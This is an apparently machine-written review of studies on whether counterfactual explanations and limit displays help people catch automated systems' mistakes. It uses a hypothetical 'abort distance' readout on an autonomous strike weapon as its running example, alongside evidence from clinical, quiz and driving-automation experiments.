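People can understand every word of an explanation and still draw conclusions it doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues, in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested for this with 200 people in Britain, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. Participants saw explanations of how a model had judged someone's risk of a chronic disease. In one, a counterfactual, they read that the person would have been at low risk with a glucose level of 150 and a body mass index of 29.

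For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The first was about something the explanation covered and the second about something it left open, so the correct answer to the second was always "impossible to infer". For the counterfactual, the second statement was about how important glucose and body mass index were to the result. Participants couldn't infer this because the counterfactual only describes one combination of changes that would have been enough to change the result.

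53 per cent judged the first statement about the counterfactual correctly, and 39 per cent recognised that they couldn't infer the second. Guessing would get a third of the answers right. People who read too much into the explanations tended to be more confident than those who saw the explanations' limits.

An operator could easily make the same mistake with an abort distance by assuming that the decision depends mostly on how far away the civilian is. Crews should know from their training that the system has other inputs, but the study can't show whether they would remember this with a number on the screen.

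Xuan and colleagues also tested a plot of how the model's prediction changes as two measurements vary and the others stay fixed. It was by far the easiest explanation to understand, and 85 per cent of answers about what it showed were correct. But people were significantly worse at recognising what they could not infer from the plot than from counterfactuals, even though a caption explained that the other measurements stayed fixed.

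A 60-metre circle on a map is a similar picture. It would probably be quicker to read and easier to understand than the sentence, but operators might also be more likely to mistake it for the system's whole reasoning. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits or adding a second explanation to cover what the first leaves out. On the map, that could be a short label beside the circle, such as "Assumes vehicle is a launcher (81%)". The caption in their own experiment is a reason to test the label before relying on it.

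All of these experiments used one-off decisions, most of them about a loan, a house, a drinker or a patient, so they couldn't show whether people read "would abort if" as a promise that the system will keep checking. The three-answer format would suit a test of this. Researchers could show operators the "would abort if" line, tell them that they have approved the strike and that the civilian has since walked to 55 metres, and ask whether the weapon will now break off. The right answer is that they can't tell from the line alone.

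## Whether counterfactuals help people catch a system's mistakes

Suppose a system proposes 100 strikes, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. Without an abort-distance display, the operator accepts 72 of the right proposals and rejects 6 of the wrong ones, making 78 correct decisions. With the display, the operator accepts 81 of the right proposals but rejects only 2 of the wrong ones, making 83 correct decisions. The display improves accuracy, but the number of wrong strikes that go ahead doubles from 4 to 8.

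Accuracy rose because the operator now accepts more proposals, and most proposals are right. Of the 24 proposals the operator rejected without the display, 18 were right. Accepting 13 of those 24 at random would have added about 10 right strikes and 3 wrong ones, slightly better than the 9 and 4 that the display added. The operator has become much worse at detecting errors. Without the display, the operator accepted 80 per cent of right proposals and 40 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 40 percentage points. With the display, the operator accepts 90 per cent of right proposals and 80 per cent of wrong ones, a gap of 10.

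An experiment can show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes only if the researchers report separately what people did when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Many studies don't report this, and some don't measure decisions at all.

### More trust, but no errors to catch

Le, Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence*, used counterfactuals to explain how confident a model was. In one example, the model predicted that a divorced or widowed person earned less than $50,000 a year, with a confidence score of 91.5 per cent. If the person had been married, the model would have made the same prediction with a score of 43.6 per cent.

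The study recruited 180 people online, half for the income task and half for a task about which employees would quit. Within each task, 30 people got no explanations, 30 got tables of counterfactuals and 30 got graphs. Everyone was asked ten questions about which of three people the model would be most confident in classifying. A right answer earned a point, a wrong one lost two, and choosing "I don't have enough information to decide" carried no penalty.

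In both tasks, people who saw counterfactuals scored significantly better than people who didn't and reported more trust in the model. The better scores are not very surprising, because people without explanations saw only the inputs and predictions and had almost no way to learn about the model's confidence. The extra trust is hard to interpret because nobody had to decide whether to accept a prediction. People may have trusted the model's wrong predictions more as well as its right ones. In the income task, people who saw graphs trusted the model more than people who saw tables, even though they weren't significantly better at predicting its confidence.

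*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) has a similar limitation. (BDI agents are programs that choose actions by reasoning about beliefs, desires and intentions.) Winikoff asked people to read about a search-and-rescue drone and a pancake-making robot, with three scenarios for each. One group got a full explanation of each action, another got no explanation, and the third got a contrastive explanation of why the machine did one thing instead of another, which left out any reasons that applied to both.

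Winikoff analysed answers from 104 people and found that contrastive explanations produced more trust than full ones, with medians of 3.67 and 3.17 out of 5 for the drone. But neither kind produced significantly more trust than giving no explanation, for which the median was 3.5. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less sure that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none.

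Winikoff regards both systems as trustworthy, so the extra trust was probably justified. But the study couldn't show whether people who read contrastive explanations would trust the drone less when it made a mistake. Winikoff also suspects that a contrastive explanation disappoints people if it rules out an alternative they hadn't considered, such as flipping the pancake by tossing it. An abort distance explains why a civilian hasn't caused the system to abort, which is little use to an operator who is wondering why it picked this vehicle.

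Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 27 people visual puzzles in which one panel of a pattern is missing. People got 37.0 per cent right on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation, either in words or as a heat map of the picture. Their confidence didn't change much when they saw the answer, but it rose significantly after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5, even though their accuracy hadn't improved.

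### What people did when the AI was wrong

In *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026), 57 participants with some experience of AI checked alerts about possible cyberattacks on drones. They checked the alerts after the event, so nobody was flying a drone or deciding whether to fire. Each participant checked 20 alerts, of which the detection system had judged 14 correctly and 6 incorrectly. A third of the participants saw only the system's verdict. Another third had a dashboard with counterfactuals and three other kinds of explanation, and the rest could get the same information by asking a chatbot.

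People with only the verdict made the right decision 62 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent with the dashboard and 71 per cent with the chatbot. But someone who agreed with every verdict would have been right 70 per cent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues also looked at cases where a person's first judgement was right and the system was wrong. In those cases, people kept to their judgement 57 per cent of the time with only the verdict, 29 per cent with the dashboard and 11 per cent with the chatbot. This closely resembles the invented operator, who became more accurate overall but worse at resisting the system's mistakes.

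The published averages are hard to reconcile, though. If each decision was a yes or no to the verdict, the figures for accuracy and agreement imply that people with the dashboard accepted 93 per cent of the correct verdicts and 70 per cent of the wrong ones. People without explanations accepted 76 and 70 per cent, so by this calculation the dashboard improved people's decisions. People with the chatbot accepted 93 and 80 per cent. The discrepancy may arise because the figures for sticking to a correct first judgement count people who never made one as zero. On either measure, the chatbot group did worst when the system was wrong, even though the chatbot drew on the same information as the dashboard. Their reported trust was almost the same as the dashboard group's (4.23 against 4.20), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

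This experiment can't isolate the effect of the counterfactuals, because everyone who could see them also had the other explanations.

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, ran a much larger experiment, with 628 people. Participants chose the best of seven exercises for a fictional person, such as Natalie, who is 62 and wants more muscle and flexibility. An ordinary explanation listed why pilates would suit her. The contrastive explanation was that many people would choose resistance training for her, but pilates does more for flexibility.

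The contrastive explanations made people better at the task once they were working without help. People who had seen them chose the best exercise 47 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for people who had seen ordinary explanations and 32 per cent for people who had never had an AI. But the contrastive explanations did not make people better at catching the AI's mistakes. When its suggestion was wrong, people followed it 58 per cent of the time with either kind of explanation. Across all the groups with AI help, people were right only 14 per cent of the time in these cases, compared with 29 per cent for people working alone.

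The experiment's design may have hidden some of the benefit. Whenever the AI was wrong, the alternative in the contrastive explanation was wrong too, so participants who rejected the AI's suggestion still had to choose from five other exercises, whereas an operator who rejects a wrong strike has already made the right decision. Even so, the experiment supports using contrastive explanations in training more strongly than using them during a mission.

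These explanations compare two choices for the same person. A counterfactual in the stricter sense would change the person, as in "If Natalie wanted only to build muscle, the AI would suggest resistance training." The most encouraging result for this stricter kind comes from *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI* (Lee and Chew, 2023). Seven therapists and ten lay people judged how well stroke survivors moved, with help from an AI. They saw both counterfactuals and explanations that highlighted the most important features of the movement. Both groups relied too heavily on the AI when it was wrong, but the counterfactuals reduced this over-reliance.

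They also required more mental effort, and what people thought helped them differed from what did. With only 17 people, the study is too small to settle much, but it is one of the few studies of counterfactuals that both measured decisions on wrong outputs and included professionals.

Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' Voice* (2024) also found that counterfactuals took longer to understand, although they could provide more insight. They tended to prefer scores for how much each feature mattered. One objection was that there are endless other possible patients, so it was unclear why they should look at this one. An operator could reasonably raise the same objection to a hypothetical civilian at 60 metres. These are stated preferences, however, and the clinicians might have caught more errors with the explanations they liked less.

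*Fool Me Once* (2024), an experiment that included clinicians and simulated real clinical decisions, found that written explanations led to severe over-reliance but could help when shown together with visual ones. An important predictor of an explanation's usefulness was whether its quality matched that of the advice. A bad explanation of bad advice is useful because it gives the reader a reason to object. An abort distance often gives no such reason, because it looks just as sensible when the system has misidentified the vehicle.

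### Giving people reasons to doubt the AI

A designer could instead show operators why the system may be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason tested this in *Adjust for Trust* (2026) with lay people answering science questions and doctors making diagnoses. Each person worked through 30 problems. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and confidence and could revise their own answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

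People who trusted the AI more also followed it more. Doctors who disagreed with an incorrect AI diagnosis switched to it 26 per cent of the time when trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. When trust was low, doctors rejected 68 per cent of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40 per cent otherwise.

Srinivasan and Thomason then added counter-explanations, which gave one or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong. Showing these only when people's trust was above 8 reduced over-reliance at those moments by 10 to 23 per cent and made decisions 8 to 20 per cent more accurate. The benefits were weaker when people saw counter-explanations every time. With an overconfident AI, people who always saw them did worse at moments of high trust than people who never did. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining counter-explanations closely once they appear with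 every answer.

Each condition had only 30 lay people or 20 doctors, but the reduction was significant in all three settings: science questions with a well-calibrated AI, the same questions with an overconfident one, and diagnoses. For a strike, a counter-explanation might read, "The vehicle could be a water tanker, since the camera cannot see the rear of the launch tubes." An abort distance, by contrast, gives no reason to think anything is wrong. Still, the experiment suggests a display may work better if it appears only when an operator has become too trusting.

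This would be hard to arrange on a weapon system. The participants reported their trust after every problem, and the researchers' attempts to infer trust from behaviour weren't accurate enough to replace asking. The participants also learned immediately whether the AI had been right, whereas a strike crew may wait weeks to find out or never find out at all. Part of the benefit may come from slowing people down. In a separate test with the science questions, a forced ten-second pause at moments of high trust also reduced over-reliance without giving people any new information, but a weapon crew may not have time for such a pause.

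Another option is to give the arguments on both sides. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, which few of them could solve. Each person judged eight AI answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. There were 25 people in each of five groups. The published results imply these acceptance rates:

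| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |
| Answer and the AI's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |

The gap between people's acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was 21 points with either two-sided arguments or the full reasoning, 17 with the one-sided argument, and 8 with the answer alone. Palod and colleagues' conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones therefore seems too strong. People accepted clearly fewer wrong answers only with the two-sided arguments, but even this is uncertain, because each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the difference between 53 and 47 per cent is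 only about six judgements.

In an earlier fact-checking study, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people did better with explanations for both sides than with a one-sided explanation when the one-sided explanation was wrong, but somewhat worse when it was right. AI can write a convincing case for a false claim, so people who read both explanations still have to work out which to believe. The two-sided explanations also did not significantly improve accuracy over showing people only the passages the system had retrieved.

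### Evidence without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested the value of such evidence more thoroughly at Google DeepMind. Participants checked whether AI-written sentences were accurate. A second AI searched the web, quoted relevant passages, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence figure. The researchers could show participants any part of this output and hide the rest. They compared ten conditions, with about 72 people in each, and focused on the 280 sentences about which the second AI was least confident. Its verdicts on these were right only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for people working alone.

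Showing only the search results and quoted passages worked best. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, people with this evidence judged 79.3 per cent of sentences correctly, significantly more than the 71.3 per cent for people working alone. When the verdict was wrong, they judged 64.0 per cent correctly, against 61.5 per cent, which was not a significant difference.

Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent when the AI was right, but made people significantly less accurate than those without help when it was wrong. Showing two opposing cases, one for "accurate" and one for "inaccurate", made no significant difference whether the AI was right or wrong, and people may have ignored them.

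In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied 308 people who answered questions with AI help. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, both correct and incorrect. But people relied less on incorrect answers when they also saw sources, or when the explanation contradicted itself. This somewhat supports the argument that a precise display exposes mistakes. However, Kim's participants could see the inconsistency within the explanation, whereas an operator would have to compare the text with the video.

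For a strike, an evidence-only display might show the best images of the vehicle, the time of each image and the positions of the people nearby, without a recommendation. It couldn't include an abort distance, because "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" reveals the system's verdict that it should not abort now. A designer could show that line only after the operator had made a first judgement, but this may not stop the operator from following a wrong verdict. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues, one group chose an exercise before seeing the AI's suggestion and a contrastive explanation, but followed wrong suggestions about as often as the others.

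The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round with more experienced participants, evidence no longer made a significant difference on the hardest sentences, and the complete output with verdicts and confidence made people worse. Unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Trained weapon operators would presumably be more like these experienced participants. They would also have much less time, since people in the earlier round checked only about 14 sentences an hour.

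### Why the results conflict

Researchers use "counterfactual" and "contrastive" for several different things. Le and colleagues changed the inputs, as an abort distance does. Buçinca and colleagues compared two choices, and Srinivasan and Thomason gave reasons why an answer might be wrong. The good results from reasons for doubt are therefore weak evidence for abort distances. Of the experiments described here, only two measured decisions on wrong outputs with counterfactuals that changed the inputs. One is the stroke study, with 17 people, and the other is the drone study, which mixed them with other explanations. (The house-price experiment by Röber and colleagues measured reliance, but not whether it was justified.)

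It also matters whether people can check an explanation for themselves. Cohen and colleagues compared several kinds of AI help on two tasks, with 20 people in each condition and an AI that got four in ten questions wrong. When the AI was wrong on visual puzzles, people who read AI-written explanations rejected its answer and found the right one only 16.2 per cent of the time. People who saw the AI's probability for each option did so 37.5 per cent of the time, though the differences between conditions just missed statistical significance.

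On logic questions from the American law school entrance test, AI-written explanations helped people most. People recovered from 47.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes when they saw these explanations, and from 27.5 per cent when they saw only its answer. With the explanations, their overall accuracy was 72.5 per cent, compared with 60 per cent for the AI alone.

A likely reason is that people can go through a written argument about a logic question step by step and find the error, while a fluent description of shapes is harder to test. But the two tasks used different AI models, so the explanations may also have differed in quality. Judging a blurry vehicle in aerial video seems closer to the visual puzzles. The operator can check the system's count of civilians against the video, but not whether the system would really abort at 60 metres.

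To catch a model's mistakes, people also need knowledge that the model lacks. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict incomes with help from a model about as good as they were. Some saw how many times out of ten the model was right in similar cases. They relied on it more when this number was high, as they should have, but their decisions didn't become more accurate. Zhang and colleagues suggest that calibrated trust improves decisions only if people have knowledge that makes up for the model's errors. Doubting the model in a hard case doesn't help much if the person finds the same case hard. In a second experiment, explanations of individual predictions had no noticeable effect even on trust calibration.

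An abort distance could work like such a confidence score. A civilian at 61 metres leaves a margin of one metre, which should prompt a closer look, while a civilian at 200 metres leaves a wide margin. But an operator watching the same video as the system may have nothing to add, though a second camera angle or a call to a nearby patrol could help.

The rankings in these experiments depend on how often the AI was wrong. In most of them it was wrong about 30 to 50 per cent of the time, which is hopefully more often than any weapon allowed into service would be. Suppose 90 out of 100 proposed strikes were right, and operators accepted right and wrong strikes at the rates Palod and colleagues found. With one-sided arguments, they would accept about 68 right strikes and 6 wrong ones, and make 72 correct calls. With two-sided arguments, they would accept about 61 right strikes and 5 wrong ones,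 and make 66 correct calls. Two-sided arguments led to higher accuracy in the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, but would lead to lower accuracy here. A commander would have to decide whether stopping one more wrong strike was worth losing about seven right ones.

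## Whether seeing a system's limits improves live supervision

A puzzle or a diagnosis stays the same while someone checks it, but a strike doesn't. The civilian keeps walking, and the supervisor has to decide when to step in as well as whether to. The ideal evidence would come from weapon crews supervising simulated strikes, some with an abort distance on the screen and some without. A search for experiments like this with weapon, drone or air-defence operators finds none, and none that gave such operators any other live counterfactual. (Armed forces and manufacturers may have run trials without publishing them.)

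The closest studies lack either counterfactuals or live supervision. Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine drone pilots about intervening in highly automated flight. Interviews can reveal what pilots find difficult, but not whether a display would help them intervene better. *ACTER* (2024) tested counterfactuals about the past actions of a program that had learned to drive. Non-expert participants saw simulated highway crashes with explanations and answered ten test questions, but they reviewed the crashes afterwards and didn't have to prevent them. The counterfactuals didn't help them diagnose or correct the failures.

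Drivers using adaptive cruise control act more like supervisors. The system brakes and accelerates to keep a set gap behind the car ahead, but its braking force is limited, and the driver has to notice when it isn't enough.

### A braking limit on the dashboard

Seppelt and Lee (2007), in *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, built a limit display, which continuously shows how close a system is to the limit of what it can handle. Their simulated cruise control was set to stay 1.5 seconds behind the car ahead and could brake at no more than 0.28 g.

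The display was a yellow shape on a small screen. Its vertical position showed headway (the gap divided by the driver's own speed), so it sank as the gap shrank. Its height showed time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed), so it grew taller as a collision came nearer. Its width showed the closing speed. The shape was a triangle like a yield sign while the driver's car was catching up or matching speed, and a trapezoid when the car ahead was pulling away. Dashed lines marked the limits. If the shape extended past the slanted pair, the cruise control had reached its 0.28 g limit.

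Simple physics shows why displaying one quantity isn't enough. Suppose the gap is 30 metres and the car ahead holds its speed. A car closing at 10 metres a second has to brake at 10²/(2 × 30), or about 1.7 metres per second squared, which the cruise control can manage. At 15 metres a second it has to brake at 3.75, which is more than the cruise control can manage. A display of the gap alone would show 30 metres in both cases. An abort distance has the same weakness, because a civilian 15 metres outside the circle will reach it in about eleven seconds at a walk but in three at a run.

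Seppelt and Lee tested the display in a simulator with 24 drivers, randomly choosing which of them would see it. Each driver made four 20-minute drives, two with the cruise control available. One of these two drives was in heavy traffic, and the car ahead kept braking harder than the cruise control could. The other had spells of rain, during which the radar lost the car ahead for up to five seconds at a time and the cruise control sped up towards 55 miles an hour as if the road were clear. A drive could include 44 failures, ranging from barely noticeable to plainly dangerous. Drivers knew about the 0.28 g limit, but nobody had told them what the dashed lines meant.

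In traffic, drivers without the display took longer to brake as the failures got worse. Drivers with the display braked sooner, took about the same time to brake at every level of severity, and left more room. They also braked in response to more of the failures and had no collisions, while the other drivers had five.

The collisions are weaker evidence than Seppelt and Lee's reported p-value of 0.025 suggests. If each collision were equally likely in either group, all five would land in the same group one time in sixteen. One or two bad drivers could also have caused most of them. The braking times are more convincing, as is the finding that both groups kept the cruise control on about two thirds of the time when nothing was failing. Drivers with the display therefore stepped in more specifically when the system was failing, which is much closer to error detection than general nervousness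 about the system would be.

Most takeovers still came late. Seppelt and Lee sorted all 163 by the speeds and distances at the moment of takeover, and classed some groups as safe and others as unsafe. In traffic, 34 of the 49 takeovers with the display were unsafe, compared with 31 of the 40 without it. Across both kinds of drive, the share of safe takeovers didn't differ significantly with and without the display. The display seems to have helped most with acting early, since drivers who had it made eight of the ten takeovers in traffic that Seppelt and Lee called proactive.

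### Why the display didn't help in the rain

In the rain, the display made no significant difference. Drivers mostly switched the cruise control off when the weather got bad, so they encountered few failures and braked in response to only 46. With so little data, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Seppelt and Lee also blame their design. The shape's colour faded from yellow to grey as the rain got heavier, to show that the readings were less reliable. The sign of a failure was that the shape froze, and the fading made this harder to see.

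But the display depended on the radar, which worked well in traffic and failed in the rain. In traffic, the brakes were the weak point, so the shape showed the danger accurately. In the rain, the shape stayed where it had last been while the radar was blind.

An abort-distance display would probably have the same strengths and weaknesses as the driving display. If the sensors correctly track a civilian from 75 metres to 65, the operator can anticipate the abort, much as drivers could anticipate reaching the braking limit. If the sensors miss a child beside the vehicle, the display is arguably worse than a frozen shape, because the number keeps changing as the other civilian moves, so the display appears to be working. Missing the child is the more serious error, and it resembles the drives in which the display had no measurable effect.

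The two displays also call for opposite responses. When the shape reaches the dashed lines, the cruise control can't cope and the driver has to act, so a driver who sees the shape growing gets ready to brake. When a civilian reaches the abort distance, the system is supposed to act by itself, so an operator who sees a civilian nearing the circle might reasonably relax.

Unlike an abort distance, a true equivalent of the cruise-control display for a weapon would show how near the system is to conditions in which it stops finding people reliably, such as failing light or thick tree cover.

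### When drivers wait for the alarm

*In-vehicle Displays to Support Driver Anticipation of Traffic Conflicts in Automated Vehicles* (He, Kanaan and Donmez) reports another driving experiment, with a display closer in form to an abort distance. The display projected up to four green bars onto the road ahead, each standing for a hypothetical case. Three bars meant that the system could stop in time if the car ahead braked at up to 0.8 g, but not if it stopped dead. If the car ahead did brake too hard for the system, the bars turned red and the system beeped three times to prompt the driver to take over.

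The 48 drivers could also do a word-matching task on a touchscreen. Each driver met eight situations with early warning signs, such as a slow tractor in front of a line of cars, and had to intervene in four to avoid a collision. A third saw only whether the automation was on, a third had the bars and alerts, and a third had both of these and a small map of the surrounding traffic.

None of the drivers with only the bars and alerts acted before an event began. When He and colleagues also counted preparations, such as moving a foot towards the brake, the odds of anticipating an event were nearly four times as high for drivers who saw only that the automation was on as for those with the bars and alerts. Drivers with the bars and alerts looked at the warning signs later and spent more time on the touchscreen. Yet they rated their trust in the automation 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale,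 and found it more useful.

Drivers with the bars did better once the event had started. When they had to intervene, they kept a longer gap than drivers without the bars, presumably because of the alert. When the automation could handle the event without them, their gaps were shorter than those of drivers without the bars.

Adding the map reversed the loss of anticipation. The odds of anticipating an event were about two and a half times as high for drivers with the map as for drivers with neither bars nor map. Drivers with the map also kept the longest gaps when they had to intervene. The map showed which vehicles were likely to get in each other's way, so drivers could work out what was about to happen. The bars showed only what the system could handle if something did happen.

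He and colleagues suspect that some drivers with the bars and alerts saw trouble coming and chose to wait for the alarm. An operator who sees a civilian heading for the 60-metre circle could likewise wait for the system to abort, and would lose several seconds if it didn't. The experiment can't show whether the bars or the alerts caused the waiting, because no one had the bars alone. The alerts also never failed, so the drivers had some reason to wait for them.

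This may explain why Seppelt and Lee's drivers became more active while these drivers became more passive. Seppelt and Lee's display came with no alarm, so the drivers had to decide when to brake. An abort rule goes further than an alarm because it is also meant to stop the system without the operator acting. Weapon operators therefore seem more likely to become passive, at least if the screen shows the distance but not where people are going.

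Lee and McGehee found in *Effects of Adaptive Cruise Control and Alert Modality on Driver Performance* that drivers could take over effectively when warned that the cruise control had run out of braking power. In a study of 48 drivers, *Keeping the driver in the loop* (Seppelt and Lee, 2019) compared such one-off warnings with continuous feedback on how close the system was to its limits. The continuous feedback led to more appropriate reliance, more proactive responses and a better understanding of the system. A warning may be enough for the emergency itself, while continuous feedback helps mostly before it.

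### Showing when the sensors are unreliable

Other driving researchers have displayed the system's uncertainty, which is closer to what an operator would need beside an orchard. In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues showed some of their 34 participants a picture of a heartbeat whose rate rose from 50 beats a minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The simulated car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the participants solved visual puzzles on a tablet. It then approached a stopped vehicle in fog and gave them seven seconds to take over.

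People with the heartbeat trusted the car less as the fog thickened, while the others' trust hardly changed. In the last 40 seconds before the takeover, when the fog was thickest, the heartbeat group shifted about 22 per cent of their viewing time to the road. Their minimum time to collision was then 2.8 seconds, against 1.6 for the others. They didn't react significantly faster, so they probably did better because they already knew what was around them.

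This is encouraging because fog interferes with sensors, as did the rain that made Seppelt and Lee's display fail. But the heartbeat didn't depend on the sensors. The researchers programmed both the fog and the heart rate, so the warning was always right. A weapon system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and its estimate would miss any weakness that nobody had found.

Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, also found that drivers shown an uncertainty symbol stayed further from a collision when the automation failed. These drivers knew more about the system's fallibility and trusted it more. Kunze and colleagues describe another 2013 experiment, by Helldin and colleagues, in which seven bars showed how well the automation was performing. Drivers with the bars looked away from the road for longer but took over faster, which is a good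 result only if the bars are accurate. Later work doesn't always measure what drivers do. In 2025, Jansen, Colley and colleagues had 50 people watch driving videos over three days, with the car's uncertainty about pedestrians drawn on them. The participants couldn't intervene, and the study measured perceptions such as safety and trust.

On a strike display, a line such as "Detection of people: poor (tree cover)" would serve the same purpose as the heartbeat. It would have to be prominent enough to lower the operator's trust in the 75-metre figure printed next to it.

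### What a glance costs

Operators can't watch the video while they are looking at the display. Kunze's participants spent about 12 per cent of their viewing time looking at the heartbeat before the takeover. They solved fewer puzzles than the other participants even when the air was clear, reported more effort, and disliked having to keep checking for changes.

Seppelt and Lee found the opposite in 2007. Their drivers answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving. In the rain, those with the display took 2.9 seconds on average to answer, against 4.1 seconds without it, and were no less accurate. The difference in traffic was similar but just missed statistical significance. In the Federal Highway Administration's *Driver Acceptance of Connected, Automation-Assisted Cruise Control* (2018), drivers spent only about 2 per cent of their viewing time on displays of what the cruise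 control was tracking, and no glance lasted longer than 0.73 seconds.

Part of the explanation may be that drivers did the restaurant task by ear, while Kunze's puzzles took visual attention that they also needed for the display. A weapon operator watching a video feed has the same conflict as Kunze's drivers. The shape was also probably easier to read at a glance than a pulse rate. "System would abort if a civilian were within 60 metres" is ten words long and takes two and a half seconds to read at an ordinary speed of about four words a second. That is more than three times the longest glance in the Federal Highway Administration's study.

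Sound could reduce the demand on operators' eyes. In Seppelt and Lee's 2019 study, a display that combined sound and pictures did better than either alone. Shull, Gaspar and colleagues, in *Using Human–Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Driving*, found that three levels of feedback on the automation's confidence might improve takeovers more when it included sound. But Lee and McGehee found that adding a sound, a vibrating seat or a pulse of the brakes to a warning icon slowed drivers' braking in severe situations. A tone that rises as a civilian nears the circle would leave the operator's eyes free, but it would compete with the radio and other alarms.

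Operators may also pay less attention to a display as they get used to it. Seppelt and Lee's drivers had a constant reason to look at theirs, because there were 44 failures in 20 minutes, or about one every 27 seconds. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display might help even more where failures are rare, because drivers then tend to neglect the automation, but they may come to neglect the display too. Kunze and colleagues cite research in which people who monitored visual uncertainty displays for a long time began to miss changes. Operators who have seen many comfortable margins in a row will probably not study the next one closely.

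### Drones and identification aids

Research on supervising uncrewed vehicles usually concerns transparency about a recommended plan, such as why the software recommends it and how uncertain it is. Kunze and colleagues cite Mercado and colleagues (2016) and Chen and colleagues (2018) among the papers that indicate benefits from showing operators uncertainty or reliability. This supports giving drone operators more than a bare recommendation, but it provides little evidence about showing abort distances, which don't include reasons for choosing the target or an estimate of how often the system is wrong.

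Identification aids for infantry are closer to the decision to fire. Typically, a device on the rifle sends a query and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet answers it. An answer almost certainly means a friend, but silence could mean an enemy or a friend with a broken transponder. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* examined how poor vision and the aid's reliability affected twelve soldiers' decisions to engage friendly or enemy targets under time pressure. However, the effect of an aid's reliability is different from the effect of telling soldiers how reliable it is.

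Some invented figures show why telling soldiers the failure rate should matter. Suppose half the people a soldier meets are enemies, enemies never answer, and one friend in five fails to answer. Someone who doesn't answer is then an enemy 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 83 per cent, of the time. If only one friend in fifty fails to answer, this rises to 98 per cent. But if one friend in five fails to answer and only one person in ten is an enemy, it falls to 36 per cent, so most people who don't answer are friends. A soldier therefore needs to know both the failure rate and roughly what share of the people in the area are enemies.

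Researchers can test whether people use such information by measuring response bias, which here is a person's overall readiness to shoot. That readiness should fall when the aid's silence is less informative. Kunze and colleagues list a study of this type of aid, by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009), among the military and aviation studies that found people performed better when they saw the system's uncertainty.

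Soldiers can adjust that readiness sensibly without getting better at telling friend from enemy by eye. Even so, a failure rate gives them a reason to doubt a particular output. A strike display could similarly show "In scenes like this, the system misses one person in ten", which might improve an operator's judgement more than showing the abort distance would.

### Asking operators for their own limit

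Operators could also supply the counterfactual themselves. In *Inverse Counterfactual for AI-Assisted Decision Support*, Ramon Alaman, Lafond and colleagues (2025) tried this with the Cognitive Shadow, a program that learns how one person makes decisions and notifies them when a new decision doesn't fit the pattern, perhaps because they are tired or distracted. The researchers had aircraft pilots in mind, but their 44 participants were students and employees of a Canadian university.

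The participants had to get an aircraft past a storm by staying on course, diverting to one of two points beside it, or flying over it. They first decided 130 ordinary cases. In 20 more, they chose the best option, named the second best, and then changed one feature until they preferred the second. For example, someone who had chosen to fly over the storm might reduce the fuel needed for a detour until the detour looked better. The original and altered cases then lie on either side of that person's decision boundary.

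On average, the altered cases didn't help the program learn, although Ramon Alaman and colleagues had hoped they would. In a final test, the program predicted 72 per cent of first choices after training on ordinary cases only, and 59 per cent when altered cases had replaced the last 20. Differences between the two groups of people probably account for some of this gap. When the researchers trained both versions on everybody's decisions, the figures were 67 and 64 per cent, not a significant difference.

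The altered cases tended to improve the program's predictions more when people had made smaller changes (r = −0.34). People who made large changes were also more likely to reject the program's advice. Ramon Alaman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which participants judging sonar predictions struggled when they could change anything, including things no one could control.

A simpler version might work for a strike. Before showing the abort distance, the screen could prompt the operator to enter how close this civilian would have to be for them to call off the strike. If the operator enters 100 metres and the system's figure is 60, the operator would abort for a civilian at 75 metres but the system would not, which gives the operator a definite reason to stop. Nobody seems to have tested this. The storm results suggest that some people don't know their own limits very precisely,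 so it would be sensible to start in training, where operators could discuss large disagreements with an instructor.

### Ten seconds in air defence

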